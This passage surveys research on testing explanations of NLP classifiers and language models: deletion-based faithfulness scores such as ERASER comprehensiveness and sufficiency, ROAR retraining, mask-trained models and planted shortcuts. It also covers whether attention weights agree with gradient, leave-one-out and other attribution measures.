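Deleting many of a prompt's tokens can even improve it. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, started from prompts that contain one worked example and deleted tokens to make a language model more accurate. Their program copies a prompt, deletes one to four random tokens from each copy, tests the copies on labelled texts, and repeats this with the better ones. Unlike input reduction, it leaves the text to be classified intact and searches for one prompt that works for every text.

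With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on six classification tasks rose from 69.6% to 77.5% after the program removed about half the tokens. The largest gain, from 66.7% to 86.5%, was in telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Many of the resulting prompts read as gibberish. Wang and colleagues also tried existing attribution and prompt-compression methods, but none reliably identified the tokens to remove.

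The prompts were chosen on one set of texts and tested on another, so the gains are not just a product of searching until something fits. It is less clear whether the prompts exploit a general regularity or a peculiarity of one model. Showing that the method works on several models does not settle this, because each model could need different gibberish prompts. The results were also fragile, since small changes to the prompt's template, such as its separators, moved accuracy on SNLI between 60.8% and 75.1%.

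Part of the gibberish has a recognizable function, because the pruned prompts usually kept some label words, such as "great" for a positive review. Removing these words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and removing the whole answer from the worked example lowered it much more. A prompt can therefore be ungrammatical and still show the model which answers to choose from and where to put them.

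### Sufficient words and the reason for a prediction

A fragment such as "did" in the Tesla question can be enough to produce the original prediction without being the reason for it, because the other words may also have contributed.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one placed her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that read only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times.

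RoBERTa, trained on complete examples, labeled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples correctly, while a word-counting model that also saw both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa's answers therefore still depended on the premise, even though the hypothesis was often enough to predict the original label. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so RoBERTa may sometimes have relied on clues in the hypothesis instead.

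How much a model relies on such clues also varies. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on complete inputs sometimes rely on one part, depending on the task and the data. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 language models with and without answer choices, always with the question present. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the choices than when they had to write their own answer, which the paper attributes to information in the choices. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 31.3 points across 12 models when the choices were missing. Some of that fall is expected, because writing an answer is harder than picking one of a few.

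The pruned prompts support the same conclusion. If deleting half the tokens raises accuracy by eight points, the deleted tokens had been affecting the model's answers, even though the remaining ones are enough for good performance. To find out whether a word contributed to a prediction, one has to change that word and keep the rest of the text. Finding a fragment that is sufficient or looks sensible does not replace that test.

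## Scoring explanations by deleting words

Deleting a word tests whether it contributed to a prediction, so deletion can also test explanations produced by other methods. If a heatmap of attention weights marks ten words as important and the model relied on them, deleting them should change the output more than deleting ten random words. This test works for any method that ranks words, and it needs no human judges or known correct explanation. Samek and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2016, removing regions of a picture in order of their supposed importance. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned it into two scores that many later studies of text models adopted.

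ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. An explanation's overlap with these passages measures its plausibility. The deletion scores are meant to measure its faithfulness.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let r be the words that an explanation marks as important in a text x, and let f(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label y. The two scores are:

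comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the marked words lowers the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words barely lowers it.

Attention weights and gradients rank words without setting a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues therefore either mark as many words as the annotators did on average, or compute each score at several cut-offs and take the mean. For comprehensiveness, with r_k as the top k% of the words, the mean is:

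(1/5) Σ_k [ f(y | x) − f(y | x without r_k) ], for k = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50

The printed formula also has a term for k = 0, which presumably means deleting nothing. The lowest cut-offs make little sense for short texts. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights, texts average 16 tokens, so the top 1% and top 5% are both less than one token and the result depends on rounding.

The review "a superb, moving film" shows how the two scores can diverge. The table covers both of the earlier classifiers, one that needs either adjective to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.95 and one that needs both:

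| Words marked | Comprehensiveness, either suffices | Sufficiency, either suffices | Comprehensiveness, both needed | Sufficiency, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| superb, moving | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

When either adjective is enough, marking only "superb" gives the best possible sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. Both scores are correct, since the word is sufficient but not necessary. Averaging over cut-offs helps only partly. Suppose one method ranks "superb" first and "moving" second, while another ranks "superb" first and "film" second. Average comprehensiveness over the top one and top two words is 0.225 for the first method and 0 for the second, but average sufficiency is 0 for both, so it doesn't show that the second method missed "moving".

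### The first results

DeYoung and colleagues scored three explanation methods and a random ranking on classifiers that combined BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer. One method, LIME, runs the model on many copies of a text with words deleted at random, then fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs. In FEVER, the model checks a claim against a source text.

| Ranking | Film reviews, comp. | Film reviews, suff. | FEVER, comp. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. |
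|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best throughout. Attention barely differed from a random ranking on FEVER, and its sufficiency on e-SNLI was worse than random. But on film reviews, attention agreed with the human annotators better than LIME did, which fits the idea that an explanation can be plausible without being especially faithful.

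The random row shows why a score means little by itself. On film reviews, deleting random words lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.058 on average, while keeping only random words lowered it by 0.330. Both figures depend on how repetitive the reviews are and how the classifier responds to text with missing words, both unrelated to the explanation.

### Lost evidence or strange input

The main objection to these scores is that a text with words deleted is out-of-distribution, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

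The effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of each test image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

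Researchers have tried to find out whether this failure is evidence of how the model handles intact inputs. They have either retrained the model after the deletions or prepared it for deletions in advance.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It scores an explanation method in four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
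2. Replace the top fraction, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each fraction.
4. Compare their accuracy on the altered test images with that of networks trained after random deletions.

A good method should lower accuracy more than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues tested plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over steps from a blank input to the real one. All three seemed to work when the original network classified the altered images. After retraining, they were no better than random deletion and usually worse. Two methods that combine 15 noisy gradient estimates by averaging their squares or taking their variance did far better than random deletion.

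Retraining removes much of the strangeness, but it also changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows this. Each example is a list of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues use inputs of 16 numbers, each input labelled by the sign of a variable z. Only the first four numbers contain z. All 16 contain a shared noise term, and each also has a little noise of its own. The researchers delete the other 12 numbers first, as the worst possible ranking would. A linear model that they do not retrain gets worse quickly, while a retrained one is unaffected until they start deleting the first four numbers. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes a useless ranking look informative.

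But the original model does use those 12 numbers. The least-squares solution generally gives them non-zero weights because they contain η, which lets the model subtract it from the first four. Deleting them leaves the noise in place. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows that this model relied on them, while ROAR correctly shows that the task does not require them. The GloVe experiments showed the same difference between what a trained network uses and what a retrained one can do without.

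ROAR can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished heatmaps using neither the model nor the data. Such a change cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry heatmaps. This bias may explain part of the success of the two noise-based methods. Hooker and colleagues observed that these methods deleted whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels. A new network can often fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing object.

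### Retraining with text

Redundant words are another difficulty for ROAR. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would mark only that word. When "great" is deleted, a new model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the explanation scores poorly.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by ranking the words again after each round. Their recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, uses it to recompute importance, masks another 10%, and so on. If the second model relies on "liked", a faithful method will now mark that word as important. On a diabetes dataset of long medical records, gradients beat random masking only in this recursive version.

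The results form a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked. The summary score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. A method scores 100% if its first deletions remove all usable information, 0 if it equals random masking, and less than 0 if it does worse. These are some of the scores, in percent, for a BiLSTM with attention and for RoBERTa:

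| Dataset | BiLSTM, attention | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients ranked first for RoBERTa on SNLI, but did worse than random masking for the BiLSTM on the same dataset. On bAbI-3, a set of synthetic questions about short stories, the integrated gradients score for RoBERTa was negative but very uncertain. Attention was among the best methods for the BiLSTM on most datasets, a more favourable result than it had in ERASER.

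The scores are also biased. Madsen, Meade and colleagues compute importance for the correct label, so the choice of words to mask can reveal that label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, a new model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. This leak raises accuracy after deletion, which makes an explanation look less faithful. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, a similar leak probably made the selected pixels look more informative than they were.

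Recursive ROAR also requires training a new model at every step, which is impractical for large language models. Because each step uses a different model, the score indicates what to expect from a type of model on a given task, but not whether an explanation of one particular model is faithful.

### Models that expect missing words

A model that learns to handle deletions before it is tested doesn't need to be retrained afterwards. Hase and colleagues trained models on texts with words erased, keeping between 5% and 50% of each text. When they removed random words from test inputs, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and what replaced the missing words hardly mattered any more.

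The explanation scores changed too. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and from 33.9 to 22.1 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models make high scores too easy because their confidence is easily pushed to 0 or 1 on unfamiliar inputs. That probably explains part of the drop. But a model trained on texts with half or more of the words missing may also learn to use whatever evidence is left, including words that merely repeat the main evidence. It would then depend less on any one set of words, and the lower comprehensiveness would be correct. The comparison cannot separate these two effects.

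In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended the approach to any number of missing words. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and the other half had between 0% and 100% of their tokens masked. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce average performance on intact texts.

They checked in two ways whether the model had learned to handle masked text. The first check masked every token, in which case a model that handles masks should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The mask-trained models met this standard, but ordinary fine-tuned models fell short, which is direct evidence that they handle masked text poorly. The second check compared the model's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. They ran it separately for each explanation method,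 because masking the most important words produces different texts from masking at random. They note that passing this check cannot prove that an input is in-distribution, but only the mask-trained models passed it consistently.

They then masked 10% of the tokens at a time, recomputing importance after each step but keeping the same model. The table shows how much lower performance was than with random masking, in percentage points averaged over all the steps. SST-2 is a two-label version of the film-review treebank.

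| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, size only | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, size only | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, size only | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, with sign | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best order of masking | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Keeping the sign of each word's score mattered more than the choice between leave-one-out and integrated gradients. Masking words in order of signed score removes those that support the label first and leaves those that count against it, which pushes the model towards the opposite answer. Performance can then fall below its level on fully masked text. Ranking by the size of the score alone mixes both kinds of word, so the test favours signed methods even when an unsigned method correctly identifies every word that affected the output.

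Of the replies to the objection, this one stays closest to the original question, because the model tested can be the same one people use, provided its training included masks.

### When the test resembles the method

The best methods in the last table are leave-one-out and beam search. Leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of masking each one. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that gives the best score, an idea that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar take from Zhou and Shah (2023). They expected such methods to do well because the model supports masking, but a test that defines importance as the effect of masking would favour them anyway. LIME, which scored best on ERASER, also ranks words by the effects of deleting them.

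Hase and colleagues went further and searched for the set of words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Even a random search, which draws sets of words and keeps the one that scores best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both methods used about 1,000 model runs. A better search, which makes small changes to improve several random sets in parallel, reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 points on BoolQ, compared with 52.0 for LIME.

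These searches give the best explanations available if importance simply means the effect of deletion, but a higher score is weaker evidence of what the model relied on when it read the whole text. When either "superb" or "moving" is enough to preserve the prediction, a search for a sufficient set can return just one of them. Searching for small sufficient sets is also close to input reduction, which found that "did" was enough for the model to keep its answer to the Tesla question.

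### Planted shortcuts

One way to avoid this circularity is to test explanations on cases where the answer is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial clues to the label in real datasets and tested whether explanation methods found them. Suppose an invented word occurs only in the positive reviews of a training set. A model trained on that set will probably learn to answer "positive" whenever the word appears, which researchers can confirm by adding the word to negative reviews. A faithful explanation of those answers should then rank the invented word first.

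Bastings and colleagues compared several configurations of four popular methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding shortcuts than those it had recommended. The large effect of the sign in the RoBERTa results also suggests that a method's name alone is a poor guide to how well it will do. Madsen, Meade and colleagues report that the planted-shortcut study and recursive ROAR led to the same broad conclusion, that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Their agreement is some evidence for this conclusion, because the two tests share few assumptions.

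The test also matches a practical use of explanations, since developers want to know when a classifier relies on an accidental clue. Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider it the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but they note that a model may behave quite differently on texts without a planted clue. A single word that decides the label is also easy to find. Because it is both necessary and sufficient for that label, finding it does not show that a method can handle duplicated evidence or words that work only in combination.

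### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A model can also get excellent deletion scores while its explanations stay the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. A second BERT model detects whether the input is an intact text, only the words marked by the explanation, or the text without those words. The wrapper sends intact texts to the original classifier. It assigns full confidence to the label when the input is only the marked words, and none when the input is the rest of the text.

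The predictions and explanations for intact texts hardly change, but comprehensiveness rises steeply:

| Explanation | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

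Sufficiency improved less on film reviews, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the marked words. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness leaves f(y | r alone) − f(y | x without r), which cannot exceed 1. The wrapper raised the average difference from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. Both terms are computed on texts with words deleted, which nobody would normally give the model, so the combined score does not depend on the model's output for the intact text.

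With the wrapper, even random words scored higher than LIME did without it. Deleting them destroys the wrapped model's confidence, so the score accurately measures the effect of deletion on that model, but it is useless for measuring how the model classifies real reviews. The experiment proves that the same explanation can score 0.18 for one model and 0.89 for another, even when the two models agree on every intact text. Ordinary classifiers have no detector like the wrapper's, and there is no need to suspect one in every benchmark result.

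Training with masks makes this kind of cheating harder if the person running the test controls the training. Using a separate model as the judge is not a safe alternative. In EVAL-X, an independent model trained on randomly masked texts predicts the label from the marked words. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, as the commas and full stops did in the earlier example. But Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still get optimal scores.

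### Controlling how much text remains

Tests for large language models often use soft deletion, in which a word's importance score sets the probability of keeping it. This avoids choosing a cut-off, but Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that it introduces another bias. They examined two scores that Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. For sufficiency, the test keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the vector to zero. For comprehensiveness, it uses one minus the score. It then measures the distance H between the model's original probabilities for the next token and the new ones:

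soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_kept) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_removed / H₀

H₀ is the distance when all the vectors are zero. Higher is better for both scores, unlike in ERASER.

A method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of them, which usually brings the output closer to the original. With Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and the gradient methods about 20. As a result, random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while the gradient methods had less than 0.09.

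Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target π. Suppose two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45. For a target of 0.6, α is 0.5 and the new scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The ranking stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

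With this control, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, another open language model. The comprehensiveness results are less clear. Grad-ELLM, a method that Huang and Chan introduce for generated text, had the highest average on both models. On one of them, though, leaving out the BoolQ dataset would put value zeroing first with 0.568, attention second with 0.567 and Grad-ELLM fourth with 0.550. On the other model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520, while random scores averaged 0.499 and beat two of the gradient methods.

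On BoolQ, removing words according to random scores gave the first model a soft comprehensiveness of 1.888, meaning that its output moved almost twice as far as when it received no words. Lost evidence cannot easily explain this, since removing every word loses more evidence. Either the partly blank text disturbed the model more than fully blank text did, or the output for blank text happened to be close to the output for the original. Fixing the number of words removed makes the comparison between methods fairer, but, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, it does not make the damaged input any more like the text the model was trained on.

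The two corrected scores also order the methods differently. Across the nine rankings compared, including the random one, Kendall's tau between average sufficiency and average comprehensiveness is 0.33 on one model and −0.22 on the other. Some methods score almost the same, so part of this disagreement may be noise. The scores also measure different properties, as the "superb" example showed, and a method that concentrates on a few decisive words can do well on one and poorly on the other. Huang and Chan warn that Grad-ELLM, which spreads importance over many words, may do less well in tests that delete the top-ranked words outright.

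## Whether attention weights match other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace gave two arguments against treating attention weights as explanations. The first is that if attention weights faithfully show how much each word mattered, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other reasonable measures of importance. The weights do not do this in recurrent classifiers, so Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap of them can mislead. Their second argument uses permuted and adversarial attention weights and does not rely on comparison with another measure.

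The first argument depends heavily on which measures to compare with attention weights and how to compare the resulting rankings. Later work has challenged both choices.

### Correlations with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers with additive attention on twelve tasks, from film reviews to hospital records. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, by the size of the gradient, and by how much deleting the word changed the output, measured in total variation distance. They computed Kendall's tau between the attention ranking and each of the other two.

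They did this for a BiLSTM and for a much simpler encoder that they call "average", which passes each embedding through a single layer on its own. Each of its hidden states therefore depends on only one word. These are mean values of tau, with a range where the figure differs between predicted labels:

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
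| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.37 means that two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.65 the share is about 82%, and at 0.1 it is 55%. On IMDB the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every review, but that mostly reflects the length of the reviews, because even a weak correlation can be significant when it is measured over many words.

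Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. The gap in tau was 0.2 to 0.25 on average, and SNLI was the only exception. But gradients and leave-one-out should agree, because both estimate what happens when a word is removed, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that both are right. The gradient score in this study is the derivative with respect to the word's entry in a one-hot vector, a long vector of zeros with a single 1 that identifies the word. That derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at that embedding, which Feng and colleagues used in input reduction as a quick estimate of leave-one-out.

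### Why the encoder makes such a difference

Jain and Wallace suspect that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures of importance because a BiLSTM mixes words in its hidden states. When they use an averaging encoder, which removes the mixing but keeps the attention mechanism, Kendall's tau rises on every dataset.

The arithmetic of the averaging encoder explains why. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient score of word t is α_t multiplied by the size of θ · h_t, the amount its hidden state would add to the logit at full weight. (This leaves out a factor that is the same for every word, and any constant terms in the encoder.) Leave-one-out also contains the weight. When word t disappears, the softmax scales up the remaining weights by 1/(1 − α_t), and the logit L changes by

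α_t / (1 − α_t) · (L − θ · h_t)

Both measures therefore have the attention weight as a factor, so some of the high correlation follows from the formulas themselves. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word also changes the hidden states at other positions, and neither formula still holds for words.

The low figures for the BiLSTM are good evidence that the attention weight on a position is a poor measure of the importance of the word there. They are much weaker evidence about whether the weight measures the importance of the hidden state, which is the vector that the weight multiplies.

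### Erasing the weights themselves

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this weaker claim. They set chosen attention weights to zero in a trained classifier, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero, which never happened during training. They left the hidden states unchanged, so the test did not penalize attention for the encoder's mixing of information across tokens. They describe this as the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet.

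Serrano and Smith used four datasets: Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp rated on five- or ten-point scales. Half of their models followed the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, which attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. The other half were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Each design came with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that combines a word with the two words on each side, or with no encoder. This made 24 models, 16 of them with encoders. In the hierarchical models, they erased only the weights on sentences.

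Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the largest weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent models, neither erasure flipped the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. The documents average only 4 to 16 sentences, so removing the most heavily weighted sentence is a large edit.

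Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since several sentences may each be enough to identify a question about sport. The formula above makes this precise, because with a linear output layer it gives the exact change in each label's logit under their procedure. If a sentence pushes the logits as much as the weighted average of all the sentences, removing it has no effect, however large its weight. The unflipped decisions therefore show that a large weight on a sentence is weak evidence that the decision depended on it, not that the weights are meaningless.

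Serrano and Smith then erased weights one after another, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, and with two others:

- The gradient ranking orders the weights by how fast the winning label's probability rises with each of them.
- The product ranking multiplies this gradient by the attention weight.

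In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller flipping set than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found a smaller set than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it found a larger one. The product ranking often did slightly better than the gradient ranking. But attention beat the random ranking in many cases, so it carries some information.

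The three-token example from the beginning shows how ranking tokens by attention can do worse than ranking them by gradient. When tokens are erased in order of attention weight, the first erasure makes the positive label more probable. When they are erased in order of gradient, the first erasure removes the token that contributes most to that label, so the label becomes less probable.

The comparison favours the gradient, which is computed for the winning label and has a sign, so it identifies the weights that support the decision. An attention weight is not tied to any label. However, the gradient is not better at every step. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the top weight in the gradient ranking flipped the decision less often than removing only the top weight in the attention ranking. The gradient's advantage comes from texts where several weights have to be removed to flip the decision.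 Serrano and Smith don't treat any of their rankings as a gold standard.

The encoder also affected how many attention weights had to be removed before the decision changed. The flat recurrent models often kept their decision until a large share of several hundred weights were gone. Models with convolutional encoders changed theirs much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, ranking weights by attention generally did about as well as ranking them by the gradient, or better. Mixing information across positions thus seems to weaken the link between positions and words, and also to make each hidden state dispensable by spreading the same evidence over many of them.

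### What a rank correlation counts

Kendall's tau counts all pairs of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters much. An IMDB review of average length has 179 words, which form 15,931 pairs, and only 880 of these include at least one of the five most important words. Suppose two methods rank the top five words identically and order the other 174 at random. Tau would then average about 0.055, although a reader would see the same words shaded in both heatmaps.

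Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. If irrelevant words were adding noise, they argue, the noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and between attention and leave-one-out in the averaging models. Both were much higher. This is a fair reply to the claim that tau is low only because of noise, but it doesn't show which words the measures disagree on, since two closely related measures may well rank even the unimportant words the same way. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words, and say it is hard to decide in advance how many words to count.

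Another study suggests that the choice of statistic matters a great deal. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and so depends mostly on the largest ones. They found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found a tau of 0.37 and about 0.1. The models differed (Mohankumar and colleagues used a one-directional LSTM), so the statistic can't account for the whole gap. Pearson correlation also has the opposite bias to tau, because one dominant word can produce a high value by itself. Still, the weak correlation that Jain and Wallace found is partly a result of the statistic they used.

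### When the other measures disagree too

Jain and Wallace don't treat the other measures as ground truth, but they argue that attention's poor agreement with several sensible measures should worry anyone who relies on it. Their argument depends on sensible measures generally agreeing with each other.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked this with newer methods. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations to Shapley values. DeepLIFT scores an input by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. Of the two approximations, Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues explained 500 texts per dataset for each of three training runs of a BiLSTM and of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT has attention in every layer, so they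 combined the layers into one score per token. These are some of the mean values of tau:

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
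| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The first column supports Jain and Wallace because, for a BiLSTM applied to film reviews, the other methods largely agree with one another but not with attention. On SNLI, attention matches the other methods about as well as they match one another. On DistilBERT, the only methods that agree are pairs that share most of their calculation, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP (0.55). Even the two approximations to the same Shapley values produce almost unrelated rankings.

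A test that requires agreement with the other methods would therefore reject every method on DistilBERT. They may all be unfaithful there, but the test cannot show that, or that attention is less faithful than the others. The methods may also disagree because they measure different things, as contribution to the logit and leave-one-out did in the three-token example.

A low tau can overstate how seriously the methods disagree. Neely and colleagues show heatmaps for one SST sentence on which the methods had an average tau of only 0.01, yet nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically". In another example, from a dataset of sentence pairs, the methods highlighted different words, and it was unclear which to believe.

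Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention, and the case for that is strong. They suggest instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition for the use at hand, perhaps together with other diagnostic tests. This alternative is less convincing, because matching intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

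### The missing sign

Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative. A weight can show that a word mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative, and attention gives both phrases positive weight, even though "good service" counted against that prediction.

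Liu and colleagues took the input with the largest score in absolute value and computed its signed leave-one-out score for the predicted label, as input reduction does. They counted a violation when the two scores had opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so for attention a violation means that removing the most heavily weighted input made the model more confident in that label. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input, because any single way may produce strange inputs.

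Across all the models without a transformer, attention had a violation rate of 0.309, compared with 0.425 for random scores and 0.095 for integrated gradients. For the transformers, the rate for attention was 0.454, hardly better than the 0.468 for random scores. The transformers in the study all answer questions about images, so these results are only indirect evidence about text.

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient nearly removed the problem in the simpler models. Liu and colleagues also tried using only the gradient's size or only its sign:

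| Score | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

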